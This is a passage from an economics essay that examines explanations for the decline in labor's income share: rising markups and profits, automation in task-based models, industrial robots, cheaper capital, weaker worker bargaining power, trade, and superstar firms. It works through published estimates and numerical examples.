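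Karabarbounis and Neiman later became more skeptical of this kind of calculation. Their 2018 paper, *Accounting for Factorless Income*, extended the American figures back to 1960 and gave the leftover a neutral name, "factorless income", because neither labor nor capital clearly earns it. It may be profit, the return on assets that statisticians don't count, or the result of economists misjudging the cost of capital.

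If the income left after subtracting labor and capital costs is profit, then profit averaged just under 20 percent of business value added between 1960 and 1980, fell to almost nothing in the early 1980s, and recovered to about 15 percent by the 2000s. Inflation-adjusted interest rates moved in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.91. They were low, then jumped, then came down. If the calculation instead assumes a constant interest rate of 5 percent, profit has risen by only a few percentage points since the early 1980s.

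Market power is unlikely to follow interest rates so closely, though it could depend on them to some extent, for instance because cheap credit makes mergers easier. Karabarbounis and Neiman ran the same calculation on housing and found a "profit share" that swings even more widely than the one for business and moves with it. Market power can hardly explain why the housing share rose when rates fell, since homeowners in effect rent from themselves.

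Uncounted assets could plausibly explain the leftover since the 1980s. But to explain it before 1970, they would have had to be worth nearly 60 percent of the whole capital stock, at a time when software barely existed. The two economists lean toward the explanation that the cost of capital has been misjudged. They calculated the return firms would have to require for nothing to be left over. Over half a century, it ranged from a little above 10 percent to a little above 5 percent and was much steadier than Treasury yields. It also rose between the 1980s and the 2000s, while Treasury yields were falling. They admit that they can't explain the gap between the required return and Treasury yields.

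The disagreement with Barkai is about the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rather than government bonds. Barkai assumes that this premium stayed constant and cites several studies in which it was flat or falling. Karabarbounis and Neiman cite other research in which a rising reward for risk widened the gap between firms' borrowing costs and Treasury yields. If the premium had risen by three points over the thirty years, Barkai's estimated increase in profit would fall from about 15 points to 10. (The starting figure differs from the 13.5 because this version of the test uses a slightly different baseline.) That is a large correction, but most of the increase remains.

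A second problem, the starting date, is more damaging to the idea that profit is unusually high today. Barkai's series begins in 1984, near the peak in real interest rates and the low point of measured profit. *70 Years of US Corporate Profits* (Barkai and Benzell 2018) extends the series back to 1946 and finds that profit's share fell until the early 1980s and has risen since, but remains below its level just after the war. Labor's share was also higher then, so capital costs must take a larger share now. By this method, the share labor has lost since 1984 went to profit, but the share it has lost since the 1940s went to capital costs.

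Extending these estimates to the present creates a puzzle because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. In the economy with 300 of capital, a two-point rise in the real rate lowers measured profit by six points. An estimate that used Treasury yields in this way would probably show profit falling while labor's share was setting record lows.

### Inferring markups from company accounts

The other approach avoids the cost of capital. It uses a firm's sales, its spending on inputs that it can adjust quickly, and the *output elasticity* of those inputs, which is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses one percent more of them.

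Suppose a firm has sales of $100 and spends $70 on such inputs, with an output elasticity of 0.85. Using one percent more of them costs 70 cents and produces 0.85 percent more output, which is worth 85 cents at the current price. The firm is selling for 85 cents what costs it 70 cents to make, so its markup is 85/70, or 1.21. In general,

$$\text{markup} = \text{output elasticity} \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{variable cost}}$$

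If the spending later falls to $53 while sales and the elasticity stay the same, the markup becomes 0.85 × 100/53, or 1.60.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, did this for listed American companies in every year since 1955, using accounts from the Compustat database. They measured variable cost as cost of goods sold, an accounting item that covers materials and some of the labor used in production. They found that the average price rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent above it in 2016. In the formula, almost all of this rise comes from variable cost falling relative to sales, because the estimated elasticity hardly changed.

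The median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups became much higher and because sales moved toward the firms that charged them. If these estimates are right, a minority of companies gained much more pricing power while the typical company gained none, which is close to what people fear from AI.

### Costs that moved to overhead

Companies report most of their other operating costs, including marketing, research, management and many salaried staff, as "selling, general and administrative expenses", or overhead. The line between overhead and cost of goods is loose, and Compustat follows each company's own classification. Hourly workers usually count as a cost of goods and salaried workers as overhead. A firm that puts its production staff on salaries can thus reduce its reported cost of goods without saving any money, and the formula will give it a higher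 markup.

James Traina repeated the estimate in 2018 with the cost of goods and overhead added together and found no evidence that markups had risen. Karabarbounis and Neiman got a similar result. In their figures, sales rose from 1.14 times total operating costs in 1980 to 1.22 times in 2014, so operating costs fell from about 88 cents of each dollar of sales to 82 cents. Higher overhead offset most of the fall in the cost of goods. The ratio of sales to operating costs rose by 7 percent, while the markup that De Loecker and colleagues reported rose by 33 percent. The ratio had already been 1.20 in 1953. Karabarbounis and Neiman found the same pattern in Britain, where including overhead shrank the upward trend by about three-quarters.

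De Loecker and colleagues also estimate markups with overhead as a separate input to production. The average markup then rises from about 1 in 1980 to 1.32 in 2016, which is far below the level in the main estimate, but the increase is still around 30 points. Supporters of the main estimate can also object that overhead is mostly a fixed cost, which doesn't belong in a calculation of marginal cost.

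Basu thinks this argument about which costs are fixed is irrelevant, because the formula works for any bundle of inputs that includes some variable ones. Fixed costs in the bundle raise its output elasticity to match. But the bundle has to be defined the same way every year. Since the boundary between the two items has moved for reasons nobody fully understands, the wider bundle is safer. He also doubts that cost of goods sold means much outside farming, mining and manufacturing, which produce only about 16 percent of private output, because it is hard to identify the goods that a company like Facebook or Goldman Sachs sells.

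That doubt looks better founded since the latest exchange. In a comment on the article, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) report that the rise in markups from 21 to 61 percent depends on sample restrictions that the article doesn't mention and that drop 27 percent of the available observations. In the full sample, markups rise much less until late in the period, and almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance firms. In a 2025 version of the comment, they add that the increase is modest without those firms. De Loecker and colleagues had written that the increase took place "in all sectors and industries", as quoted in their critics' September 2025 draft. The National Bureau of Economic Research notes that De Loecker and colleagues have written a reply and their critics a rejoinder.

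Even if the markups for individual firms were right, the average might not be. De Loecker and colleagues weight firms by sales. Suppose one company has sales of $100 and costs of $80, a markup of 1.25, and another has sales of $100 and costs of $40, a markup of 2.5. The sales-weighted average is 1.88. But together the companies sell $200 of goods that cost $120, and that ratio, 1.67, determines how much is left for labor. Weighting by costs gives the same ratio. Karabarbounis notes that switching to cost weights, or to a related average when firms' elasticities differ, greatly reduces the estimated rise in markups. He adds that Compustat's firms make up only about 30 percent of economic activity and are not a random sample.

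### Elasticities without prices

Compustat records a firm's sales in dollars but not the number of units it sold or the prices it charged, so an economist who sees sales rise can't tell whether the firm sold more units or raised its prices.

Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch showed in 2021 that measuring output in dollars of sales can make the formula useless. The firm in the earlier example spends $70 to make $100 of sales and has an output elasticity of 0.85. If it spends 1 percent more on inputs, or 70 cents, it produces 0.85 percent more and has to lower its price to sell the extra output. If it has chosen its price well, the last dollar it spends on inputs brings in exactly one more dollar of sales. The extra 70 cents of inputs therefore bring in 70 cents of sales, because the price drops by 0.15 percent. Measured in dollars, the elasticity is 0.70 rather than 0.85. Putting 0.70 into the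 formula gives 0.70 × 100/70, which is 1, and the result would be 1 for any firm that prices this way, whatever its true markup.

An estimate above 1 must then reflect something else. Karabarbounis shows that if the bundle includes inputs that a firm can't adjust freely, the formula measures the gap between an input's price and its full cost to the firm. Employers' power over wages creates the same kind of gap. Basu cites work by Monica Morlacco on when economists can reinterpret high markups as power over suppliers. A firm that underpays its workers may look the same in these data as one that overcharges its customers, though the two problems call for different remedies.

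Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti take a more favorable view in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*. They had data on firms' prices as well as their sales, so they could compare estimates made with and without prices. They conclude that sales data alone can't give the average level of markups but do track the trend and the differences between firms reasonably well. If they are right, Bond and his coauthors have undermined the 61 percent level but not necessarily the 40-point rise. The problems with overhead and the sample would still affect the trend.

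### The profits a high markup implies

The simplest objection to the 61 percent is that the profits it implies are too large a share of income. With constant returns to scale, a markup of 1.6 leaves 38 percent of income as profit. Labor gets about 60 percent, which would leave 2 percent to pay for every building, machine and piece of software in the country.

Counting what firms buy from each other makes the problem worse. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods and pays $50 to suppliers, roughly the American average. At a markup of 1.61, the goods cost $62 to make, of which labor and capital together account for $12. Value added is $50, so the markup on value added is 50/12, or more than 4, and about three-quarters of value added is profit. Basu allows for the slightly increasing returns that De Loecker and colleagues had estimated, which lowers profit a little, to about 35 percent of sales or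 70 percent of GDP, but wages and profits would still add up to more than the country produces.

The table converts several estimates to a common basis, including one by Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who estimated the cost of capital firm by firm, and one by Robert Hall, who inferred markups in 60 industries from how much output grew when inputs grew. The conversions assume that half of sales goes to suppliers, and the last column assumes that no part of the markup pays for fixed costs.

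| Estimate | End year | Markup on sales | Markup on value added | Profit, share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkai, earlier draft | 2014 | n/a | 1.19 | 16% |
| Gutiérrez and Philippon | 2015 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Hall | 2015 | 1.30 | 1.86 | 46% |
| De Loecker and colleagues, overhead as an input | 2016 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 48% |
| De Loecker and colleagues, main estimate | 2016 | 1.61 | 4.13 | 76% |

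Only the top two rows, both based on estimates of the cost of capital, leave enough for wages. Hall's figure avoids the problem if economies of scale account for the whole markup, as his method in effect assumes, but then technology would have had to get 1.6 percent worse in 2015, which is also absurd. Output in American business grew 3.5 percent that year and inputs grew 2.7 percent. With economies of scale as large as a markup of 1.9 requires, the growth in inputs alone would have raised output by about 5.1 percent. Basu suspects that firms work their staff and machines harder in good years, which makes output seem to respond more strongly to inputs than it does.

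The main estimate of De Loecker and colleagues has a similarly odd implication, that adding capital would reduce output. Firms spend about 80 percent of sales on labor and supplies. Multiplying that share by a markup of 1.61 implies that one percent more of both would raise output by 1.3 percent. But De Loecker and colleagues estimate that one percent more of all inputs, including capital, raises output by only 1.05 percent. Basu grants that this calculation treats the average markup as if one representative firm charged it, and that firms with very high markups might look different if examined individually. He asked De Loecker and colleagues to publish the firm-by-firm results.

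The timing doesn't fit well either. Most of the estimated rise in markups occurred in the 1980s and 1990s, when labor's share was fairly steady, and labor's large losses came after 2000. Gutiérrez and Philippon's estimate fits better because it is roughly flat until 2000 and then rises.

### Markups that pay for fixed costs

A company can have a high markup without a high profit if it has large fixed costs, as an AI developer does when it spends heavily on training. For example, a software company might sell ten million subscriptions at $10 each. Serving one more customer costs $2, so the markup is 5. The company also pays $75 million a year to the engineers who write and maintain the product. Its revenue is $100 million and its costs are $95 million, so its profit is 5 percent of sales. If it made more, rivals could hire engineers and enter the market, pushing the markup down until it only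 just covered the cost of writing the software.

A rising markup in such a company need not hurt workers either, because the $75 million consists mostly of salaries. If the company replaced 100 call-center staff with a program that took 100 engineers to maintain, its marginal cost would drop and its markup would rise, while labor's share could go up. The effect on labor depends on who receives the money spent on fixed costs and how much profit is left after those costs.

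De Loecker and colleagues also measured profit directly and found that it rose from 1 percent of sales in 1980 to 8 percent in 2016. In 1980, at a markup of 1.21, $100 of sales exceeded marginal cost by about $17, of which $1 was profit and $16 went to overhead and other fixed costs. By 2016 the excess was about $38, of which $8 was profit and $30 went to fixed costs. By their figures, about two-thirds of the increase in the excess over marginal cost went to fixed costs and one-third to profit.

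It is unclear whether fixed costs doubled. Karabarbounis accepts that markups have risen and that this has mattered for labor, but he thinks the size of the estimated rise makes no economic sense. Earlier research found constant or decreasing returns to scale in the typical industry, which is hard to reconcile with large fixed costs. A shift from factories to software might well have raised fixed costs across the economy, but markups rose mostly within industries, and nobody has identified what would have raised fixed costs so much inside each one. If fixed costs did not double, either the estimated markups are too high or the measured profits are too low.

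The article's profit figure, 8 percent of sales, may be its most useful number. If listed firms also pay half of their sales to suppliers, that is 16 percent of value added. Karabarbounis and Neiman's calculation gives about 15 percent when they treat all the leftover income as profit, and Barkai's earlier draft gives 15.7 percent. These estimates aren't fully independent, since all of them need an assumption about the cost of capital. Barkai's published figure is also only half as large. But the estimates are at least compatible with what workers receive.

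The estimated increases in markups are also more than large enough to explain the fall in labor's share. Basu calculated that a 7 percent rise in markups would account for all of the fall since 1980, after correcting for self-employment. Explaining the 4.5 to 6 percentage points lost since 2000, from a starting share of 64 percent, would take a rise of 8 to 10 percent. Barkai's earlier draft implies that the markup on value added rose by 17 percent between 1984 and 2014. If that is right, something else must have raised labor's share by several points over the same years. Automation is an unlikely candidate, because it should have lowered labor's share.

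## Testing whether automation lowered labor's share

If published estimates overstate the rise in markups, something else must explain part of the fall in labor's share since 2000, and automation is the leading candidate. Economists who study automation look at the labor shares of individual industries, the pay of different groups of workers, and employment in areas where firms installed robots. The debate over markups made little use of this evidence.

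### A hundred tasks

Much of this research uses a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University. In the model, production is a list of tasks, and a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. If a clerk is paid $3.00 per insurance claim and a program can process one for $2.10, the firm switches to the program and saves 30 percent, and the clerk loses that task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) write in *A task-based approach to inequality* that automation of this kind always reduces labor's share.

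Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, an output of $100 million and 100 tasks, with $1 million spent on each. People do 70 of the tasks and machines do 30. Nobody charges a markup, so labor's share is 70 percent and average pay is $70,000. Then machines take over ten of the people's tasks and do each for 30 percent less, and labor's share drops to 60 percent.

That ten-point drop holds if firms keep spending the same amount on every task. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms spend less on the tasks that became cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, labor's share falls by about nine points.

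The productivity gain is only 3 percent, because firms save 30 percent on tasks that made up a tenth of their costs. If labor's share falls from 70 to 60 percent, total pay rises only if output grows by more than a sixth, since 60 percent of $117 million is about the same as 70 percent of $100 million. Whether output grows that much depends on how many more machines firms can get.

| | Output | Labor share | Average pay | Owners' income |
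|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | 70% | $70,000 | $30m |
| Machines take ten tasks and are scarce | $110m | 60% | $66,000 | $44m |
| Machines take ten tasks and are plentiful | $124m | 60% | $74,400 | $49.6m |
| New tasks appear, output unchanged | $124m | 65% | $80,600 | $43.4m |

In the second row, firms can add only 23 percent more machines. They bid against each other, which raises the cost of using each machine by about a fifth, and workers end up poorer. In the third row, firms can buy all the machines they want at the old cost, so they add 65 percent more. Owners' total income rises by more than in the second row, but they earn no more per machine than before. Competition makes firms pass the saving on to buyers of the product, and pay rises by 6 percent while labor's share falls by ten percentage points.

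The last row adds *reinstatement*, Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines. Five of the old machine tasks become obsolete and five new tasks for people replace them, so people do 65 of the 100. (If no old tasks disappeared, it would take about 14 new ones to bring labor's share back to 65 percent.) A falling labor share can thus mean fast automation, too few new tasks, or both.

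### Measuring displacement from industry accounts

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, inferred changes in the mix of tasks from industry accounts because there is no direct count of tasks. They took the change in each industry's labor share, subtracted the part that wages and the cost of capital would explain, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, and attributed the rest to a changing task mix. They called this remainder displacement if it was negative over a five-year window and reinstatement if it was positive.

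Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labor by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two nearly canceled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year, most of all in manufacturing, and reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent. The difference compounds to about a tenth over thirty years. A tenth of a labor share of about 65 percent is around 6.5 points, close to the whole measured fall.

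The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because displacement is itself calculated from the labor share. Displacement here is any fall in an industry's labor share that remains after adjusting for wages and capital costs, so a cartel that raised its prices would show up as automation.

The later work deals with this directly. In the appendix to their study of wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*, allow for markups that differ across industries. Apart from a residual for other technologies, their equation rearranges to

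$$\text{automation's part} = \text{fall in labor share} - \Delta\mu + s_K\left[(1-\sigma_L)\,\Delta w - (1-\sigma_K)\,\Delta R\right]$$

with every change in percent. Here Δμ is the rise in the markup, *s<sub>K</sub>* is capital's share, Δ*w* and Δ*R* are the changes in wages and in the cost of capital, and the two σ terms are elasticities that govern how the labor share responds to each.

Karabarbounis's figures imply that labor's share in manufacturing fell from roughly 62 percent in 1987–2003 to 50 percent in 2005–2021, a drop of 19 percent. Suppose wages rose 20 percent more than the cost of capital, capital's share was 0.4 and both elasticities were 0.8. The last term then adds 1.6 points. If manufacturers' markup rose by 5 percent, automation accounts for 19 − 5 + 1.6, or about 16 percent. If it rose by 17 percent, the economy-wide figure implied by Barkai's earlier draft, automation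 accounts for only about 4 percent. The choice of markup figure changes the result by 12 points, far more than the 1.6-point correction for wages and capital, so estimating automation's effect from industry accounts alone requires first settling how much markups rose.

### Workers' pay and industrial robots

Comparing workers within an industry can partly separate the effects of automation from those of price rises. Automation at a car company should hurt assembly-line workers more than designers. A price rise lowers labor's share of the company's income, but there's no obvious reason for it to hurt the assembly-line workers more.

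Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace and followed their pay from 1980 to 2016. Each group's displacement by automation depends on where it works, how much labor's share fell there, and how far the group specialized in routine jobs. If automation cut labor's share in an industry by 20 percent, a group that earns half its wages there and is one and a half times as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry's average worker has a displacement of 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 percent. A group that earns the same share of its wages from the industry but has half the average concentration in routine jobs has a displacement of 5 percent.

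Wages fell furthest behind in the groups with the most displacement, and this accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over the period. Rising markups, concentration and the decline of unions did not appear to play a major role. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that their measure of displacement captures some offshoring, though it captures more automation.

This is better evidence than the decomposition, because relative pay, which the method did not use, moved as the theory predicts. It still depends on the assumption that only routine tasks can be automated, and at the same rate for every group in an industry. It also explains only which workers lost ground relative to others, and markups could have lowered labor's share by several points without changing relative pay much.

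*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of robots on workers directly instead of inferring it from the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. They measured each zone's exposure by combining advances in robotics in each industry with the mix of industries that employed people there, so a zone with many car plants had high exposure whatever its own employers decided. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In the working-paper version, the estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and from 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

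In a zone with 100,000 adults, of whom 60,000 work, one more robot per thousand workers means 60 more robots. If the share of adults who work falls by 0.2 points, the zone loses 200 jobs, or a little over three per robot. Before 1990, the most exposed zones were on a similar path to the others, so it is less likely that they were already declining for other reasons. Exposure to robots was only weakly related to Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment.

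But robots explain only a small part of the fall in labor's share. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. If the local effects held nationally, total pay would be about 0.75 percent lower, which would reduce labor's share by about half a percentage point if output were unchanged. Whether they hold nationally is uncertain, because cheaper cars benefit people everywhere, not just where the robots are installed. Automation could account for most of the fall only if software and other machinery reduced labor's share far more than robots did.

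### Which industries fit

If automation is the main cause, labor's share should have fallen most in the industries where machines took over the most work. The table shows how much each industry contributed to the average fall of 6.1 points. Each contribution is Karabarbounis's figure for the change in the industry's labor share between 1987–2003 and 2005–2021, multiplied by the industry's share of value added.

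| Industry | Change in labor share, points | Contribution to the fall, points | Fit with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −11.6 | 1.6 | Good: robots and computer-controlled machinery |
| Wholesale | −14.3 | 0.7 | Partial: warehouse systems, but also very large distributors |
| Retail | −7.1 | 0.4 | Partial: checkout and stock software, but also large chains |
| Information | −7.3 | 0.3 | Unclear: much of its output is software, which the accounts treat as capital |
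| Construction | −8.7 | 0.4 | Poor: most building work is still manual |
| Mining and oil | −13.9 | 0.2 | Poor: oil prices move income without changing anyone's work |
| Health care | −5.1 | 0.3 | Poor: care remains labor-intensive |

Manufacturing fits the automation explanation best, and it contributed more than any other industry to the fall in labor's share. It is also the industry most exposed to imports, so the fit doesn't rule out trade as a cause. Wholesale is harder to interpret. Barcode scanners and inventory software did replace clerks and pickers, but labor's share fell 14 points in wholesale, more than in manufacturing, and few people would guess that wholesalers automated more than car makers did. The growth of large, efficient distributors could also explain the fall, but that can't be tested with industry averages.

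Construction is the main problem for explaining the fall by automation alone, because its labor share fell by more than retail's even though builders automated little. Government accounts for another 1.2 points of the average fall and charges no markup, but statisticians impute part of its capital income, so it is weak evidence for either side. Labor's share rose a little in agriculture and utilities, both heavily mechanized long ago. This is less of a problem, because the model ties the fall to new displacement, not to how many machines an industry already has.

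Automation seems able to explain much of the fall in labor's share in manufacturing and some of the fall in trade, but perhaps a fifth of the private-sector decline is hard to explain this way.

### Cheaper capital and the elasticity dispute

Firms may also have used more machines because machines became cheaper. Between 2001 and 2021, the price of computers and electronics fell by 52 percent, while prices rose by 15 percent for vehicles, 59 percent for food and 75 percent for education. Interest rates and corporate taxes also fell in many countries, which helps explain why labor's share fell in places as different as India and France.

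Cheaper capital lowers labor's share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. In 2008 Robert Chirinko surveyed earlier research and found that most estimates were below 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman later estimated 1.25, and Joachim Hubmer's 2023 estimate is also above 1. At 1.25, the cost of capital would have to fall by about 40 percent relative to product prices to cut labor's share from 64 to 59 percent. The cost of computers has fallen that much, but the cost of buildings and vehicles has not. At 0.8, the same fall in the cost of capital would raise labor's share by between three and four points, so automation or markups would have had to lower it by that much more to bring it to 59 percent.

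Karabarbounis gives two reasons to favor the higher figures. First, studies that find low elasticities usually compare places or firms with different wages, but leave out other influences that vary with wages. Second, a study of single plants misses much of the substitution in an economy. In his example, one firm uses only labor and another uses only machines. A plant-level study would find an elasticity of zero, but the industry as a whole behaves as if its elasticity were 3, the rate at which customers switch between the two firms' products.

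Real plants are less extreme. Suppose two plants have equal sales, but one spends 20 percent of its costs on capital and the other 60 percent. Within each plant, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5. If capital becomes 10 percent cheaper, its share of costs inside the plants falls by about one point, because neither plant adds enough machines to offset the lower price. But the machine-heavy plant can undercut its rival, and if the elasticity of customer demand is 3, its extra sales add back about 0.8 of a point. The elasticity of substitution for the two plants combined is about 0.9.

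The argument about aggregation is correct, but aggregation alone doesn't raise the aggregate elasticity above 1. In this example, customers' elasticity would have to exceed 3.5. New firms with more machinery, or production that moves to another industry or country, would also raise the aggregate elasticity, but no study confined to one industry can measure those effects. Their combined size remains uncertain. An estimate of 1.25 is defensible, but the true value could easily be below 1.

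It is even harder to test whether better machines lowered labor's share. An economist can explain the same fall by claiming either that machines became more productive and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, or that machines became less productive and the elasticity is below 1. Karabarbounis considers this explanation nearly impossible to refute. That is a reason to prefer the task model, which researchers can check against data on robots and routine jobs.

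### Unions, employers' power and trade

A loss of bargaining power among workers is a plausible explanation for the fall in labor's share. To account for a fall from 64 to 59 percent, it would have to widen the gap between what an extra worker adds and what that worker earns by about 8.5 percent. Some episodes seem to fit this explanation. In the United States, labor's share rose in some series when the New Deal strengthened unions in the 1930s, and in Germany it fell faster after the Hartz reforms weakened workers' bargaining position in the 2000s.

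Across countries, declines in labor's share do not consistently match declines in collective bargaining or minimum wages. The share of employees with the right to bargain collectively has dropped by about 7 percentage points in the average rich country since the early 2000s, but labor's share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where that coverage stayed high and fairly stable. Labor's share fell in Australia, France and the United States, where minimum wages fell relative to typical pay, and also in Canada, Korea and Spain, where they rose.

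Karabarbounis also cites recent studies of individual employers and concludes that their power over wages has declined, as he would expect when the internet makes it easier to look for another job. But one of those studies, published by Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein in 2022, found that employers' power in American manufacturing declined from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then rose sharply. That rise coincided with the fall in labor's share. Employers' power therefore deserves more weight than Karabarbounis gives it, at least in manufacturing, though it would not explain why labor's share also fell in so many other countries.

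The trade explanation has the same problem. In the textbook account, a rich country that opens to trade moves toward industries that use a lot of capital, and a poor country moves toward industries that use a lot of labor. Labor's share should fall in the first and rise in the second, but it fell in China, India and Mexico as well. It also fell in industries that trade little. Free movement of capital could explain the fall in poorer countries, but it should have raised labor's share in richer ones.

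Globalization may still have contributed to the fall in labor's share. It made imported machinery cheaper everywhere, which helped lower the cost of capital. Cheap imported parts may replace workers more than they replace domestic machines, and foreign investment spreads new technology. Karabarbounis calls globalization's role an open question. He thinks the most plausible causes of the fall are technological, but acknowledges that this isn't necessarily the dominant view.

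### Who gained from past automation

How much owners of capital gained depends on whether machines were scarce. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) combines a task model with survey data on the pay and wealth of 28,588 British workers. In its simulations, automating routine jobs raises the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 100, by 2.1 points for wages and 6.9 for wealth. Wealth inequality rises because savers in the model supply only so much extra capital, so automation raises the return on it, as in the second row of the 100-task table. Wage inequality rises because automation takes more tasks from low-paid workers than from high-paid ones.

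Workers who kept their tasks gained where productivity rose enough, but competition from displaced workers could hold down their pay. When machinists laid off from a car plant apply at a warehouse, they hold down pay there, even for people whose work no machine can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that large shifts in relative pay went together with modest productivity gains, as one would expect if many machines were only slightly cheaper than the people they replaced. The modest productivity gains also mean that customers gained only modestly from lower prices.

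This list omits economic profit because the task model assumes competition. Anyone can buy the claims program at $2.10, so prices fall to cost and no firm keeps the saving. If a single company owned the only such program, it could charge $2.99. In the 100-task economy with plentiful machines, a company that owned the technology for all ten tasks would collect about $3.5 million a year, and average pay would stay near $70,000 instead of rising to $74,400. Labor's share would fall to 60 percent either way. The studies of robots and routine jobs did not measure how much of the saving the makers of the machines kept.

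## Testing whether large firms account for the fall

Suppose an industry has two firms. The first pays 70 percent of its value added to workers and the second pays 40 percent. If the first firm produces four-fifths of the industry's value added, labor's share of the industry is 64 percent. If customers then move to the second firm until each produces half, labor's share falls to 55 percent, although neither firm has changed its wages, prices or machines. Economists call this *reallocation*, a change in an average that happens because sales move between firms.

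Much of the evidence about automation comes from industry averages, which can't separate reallocation between firms from changes inside them. Reallocation is also consistent with a fall that took place almost entirely within industries, since labor's share in the example drops nine points within a single industry.

### Why a superstar firm has a low labor share

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that labor's share fell mostly through reallocation, as superstar firms took a growing part of their industries. These firms are very productive, with high sales and low labor shares.

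Suppose two companies make similar lamps, and labor is 70 percent of costs at both. One spends $10 per lamp and charges $11. The other is more productive, so it spends $8 and charges $10. It undercuts its rival and still keeps a wider margin, because customers who already pay a low price have less reason to leave over a small increase. The markups are 1.10 and 1.25, and the labor shares are 63.6 and 56 percent. (A large firm can also have a lower labor share without a higher markup, if it spreads the pay of its accountants and lawyers over more sales.)

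Now suppose price-comparison websites make customers choosier. Both companies cut their prices, to $10.50 and $9.60, and labor's share rises at each of them, to 66.7 and 58.3 percent. But if the cheaper lamp's share of the market jumps from 20 to 80 percent, labor's share of the industry falls from 62.1 to 60 percent. Tougher competition can thus lower labor's share if the best firms are far enough ahead. In the model, the rise within firms and the shift in sales between them cancel exactly if productivity follows a Pareto distribution, the skewed pattern that economists usually assume. Labor's share falls only if productivity is more skewed than that.

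Autor and colleagues derive seven predictions. Sales should have become more concentrated, and labor's share should have fallen most in the industries where concentration rose most. The fall should come more from reallocation between firms than from a decline at the average firm. In the concentrating industries, reallocation should be largest and productivity should have grown faster. The average markup, weighted by firm size, should have risen more than the typical firm's. Other rich countries should show the same patterns. They report support for all seven, though it is much stronger for some than for others.

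### Thirty years of census data

Every five years the Economic Census collects sales and payroll from workplaces across most of the private economy. Autor and colleagues used the censuses from 1982 to 2012 for 676 industries in six sectors, which account for about 80 percent of employment and GDP. The census records value added only in manufacturing, so in the other sectors they measured labor's share as payroll divided by sales.

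Concentration rose in all six sectors. Over the thirty years, the four largest firms' share of sales grew by about 14 percentage points in the average retail industry, about 6 in manufacturing, and a little under 5 in wholesale and services. Their share of employment grew more slowly than their share of sales. The largest firms also became more specialized. The largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than 9 by 2012. A company like Amazon, which has expanded into many industries, is an exception.

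Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) found in *From Good to Bad Concentration* that in the manufacturing industries most exposed to imports, the eight largest firms' share of domestic production had risen by 6.7 percentage points since 1997. Counting imports as part of the market cuts that rise to 1.6 points, but these industries make up only about a tenth of the private economy.

Labor's share fell more in industries where concentration rose more. When the 20 largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained 10 points of market share over five years, labor's share of value added typically fell about 2.3 points more than in an industry where concentration stayed the same. The relationship is negative in all six sectors and nearly twice as strong in high-tech industries. It disappears when concentration is measured by employment, as one would expect if superstar firms sell a lot with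 few workers. Autor and colleagues also found that the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese imports did not lose more labor share than others, which weakens the case for trade as a cause.

To separate reallocation from change inside firms, they used a formula that splits labor's share into two parts:

$$S = \bar{S} + \sum_i (\omega_i - \bar{\omega})(S_i - \bar{S})$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the labor share of firm *i*, ω<sub>i</sub> is its share of the industry's value added, and a bar marks a simple average, which counts every firm equally. The sum is positive if large firms have high labor shares and negative if they have low ones. In the two-firm example, the simple average stays at 55 percent while the sum falls from 9 points to zero. The table applies this method to firms that survived from one census to the next and adds the effect of firms entering and leaving.

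| Change in percentage points, 1982–2012 | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Entry and exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, payroll as share of value added | −2.9 | −13.2 | 0.0 | −16.1 |
| Manufacturing, payroll as share of sales | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, share of sales | 4.4 | −5.4 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, share of sales | 4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
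| Services, share of sales | 1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation, share of sales, from 1992 | 0.4 | −3.3 | 1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, share of sales, from 1992 | 4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 3.2 |

Reallocation lowered labor's share in every sector, and the average firm's labor share rose outside manufacturing. But labor's overall share fell little there. In wholesale, the oddest case, Karabarbounis found that labor's share of value added fell 14 points, yet payroll hardly changed as a share of sales. Wholesalers must therefore have kept more of each dollar of sales after paying suppliers, but we can't tell from these data which wholesalers did.

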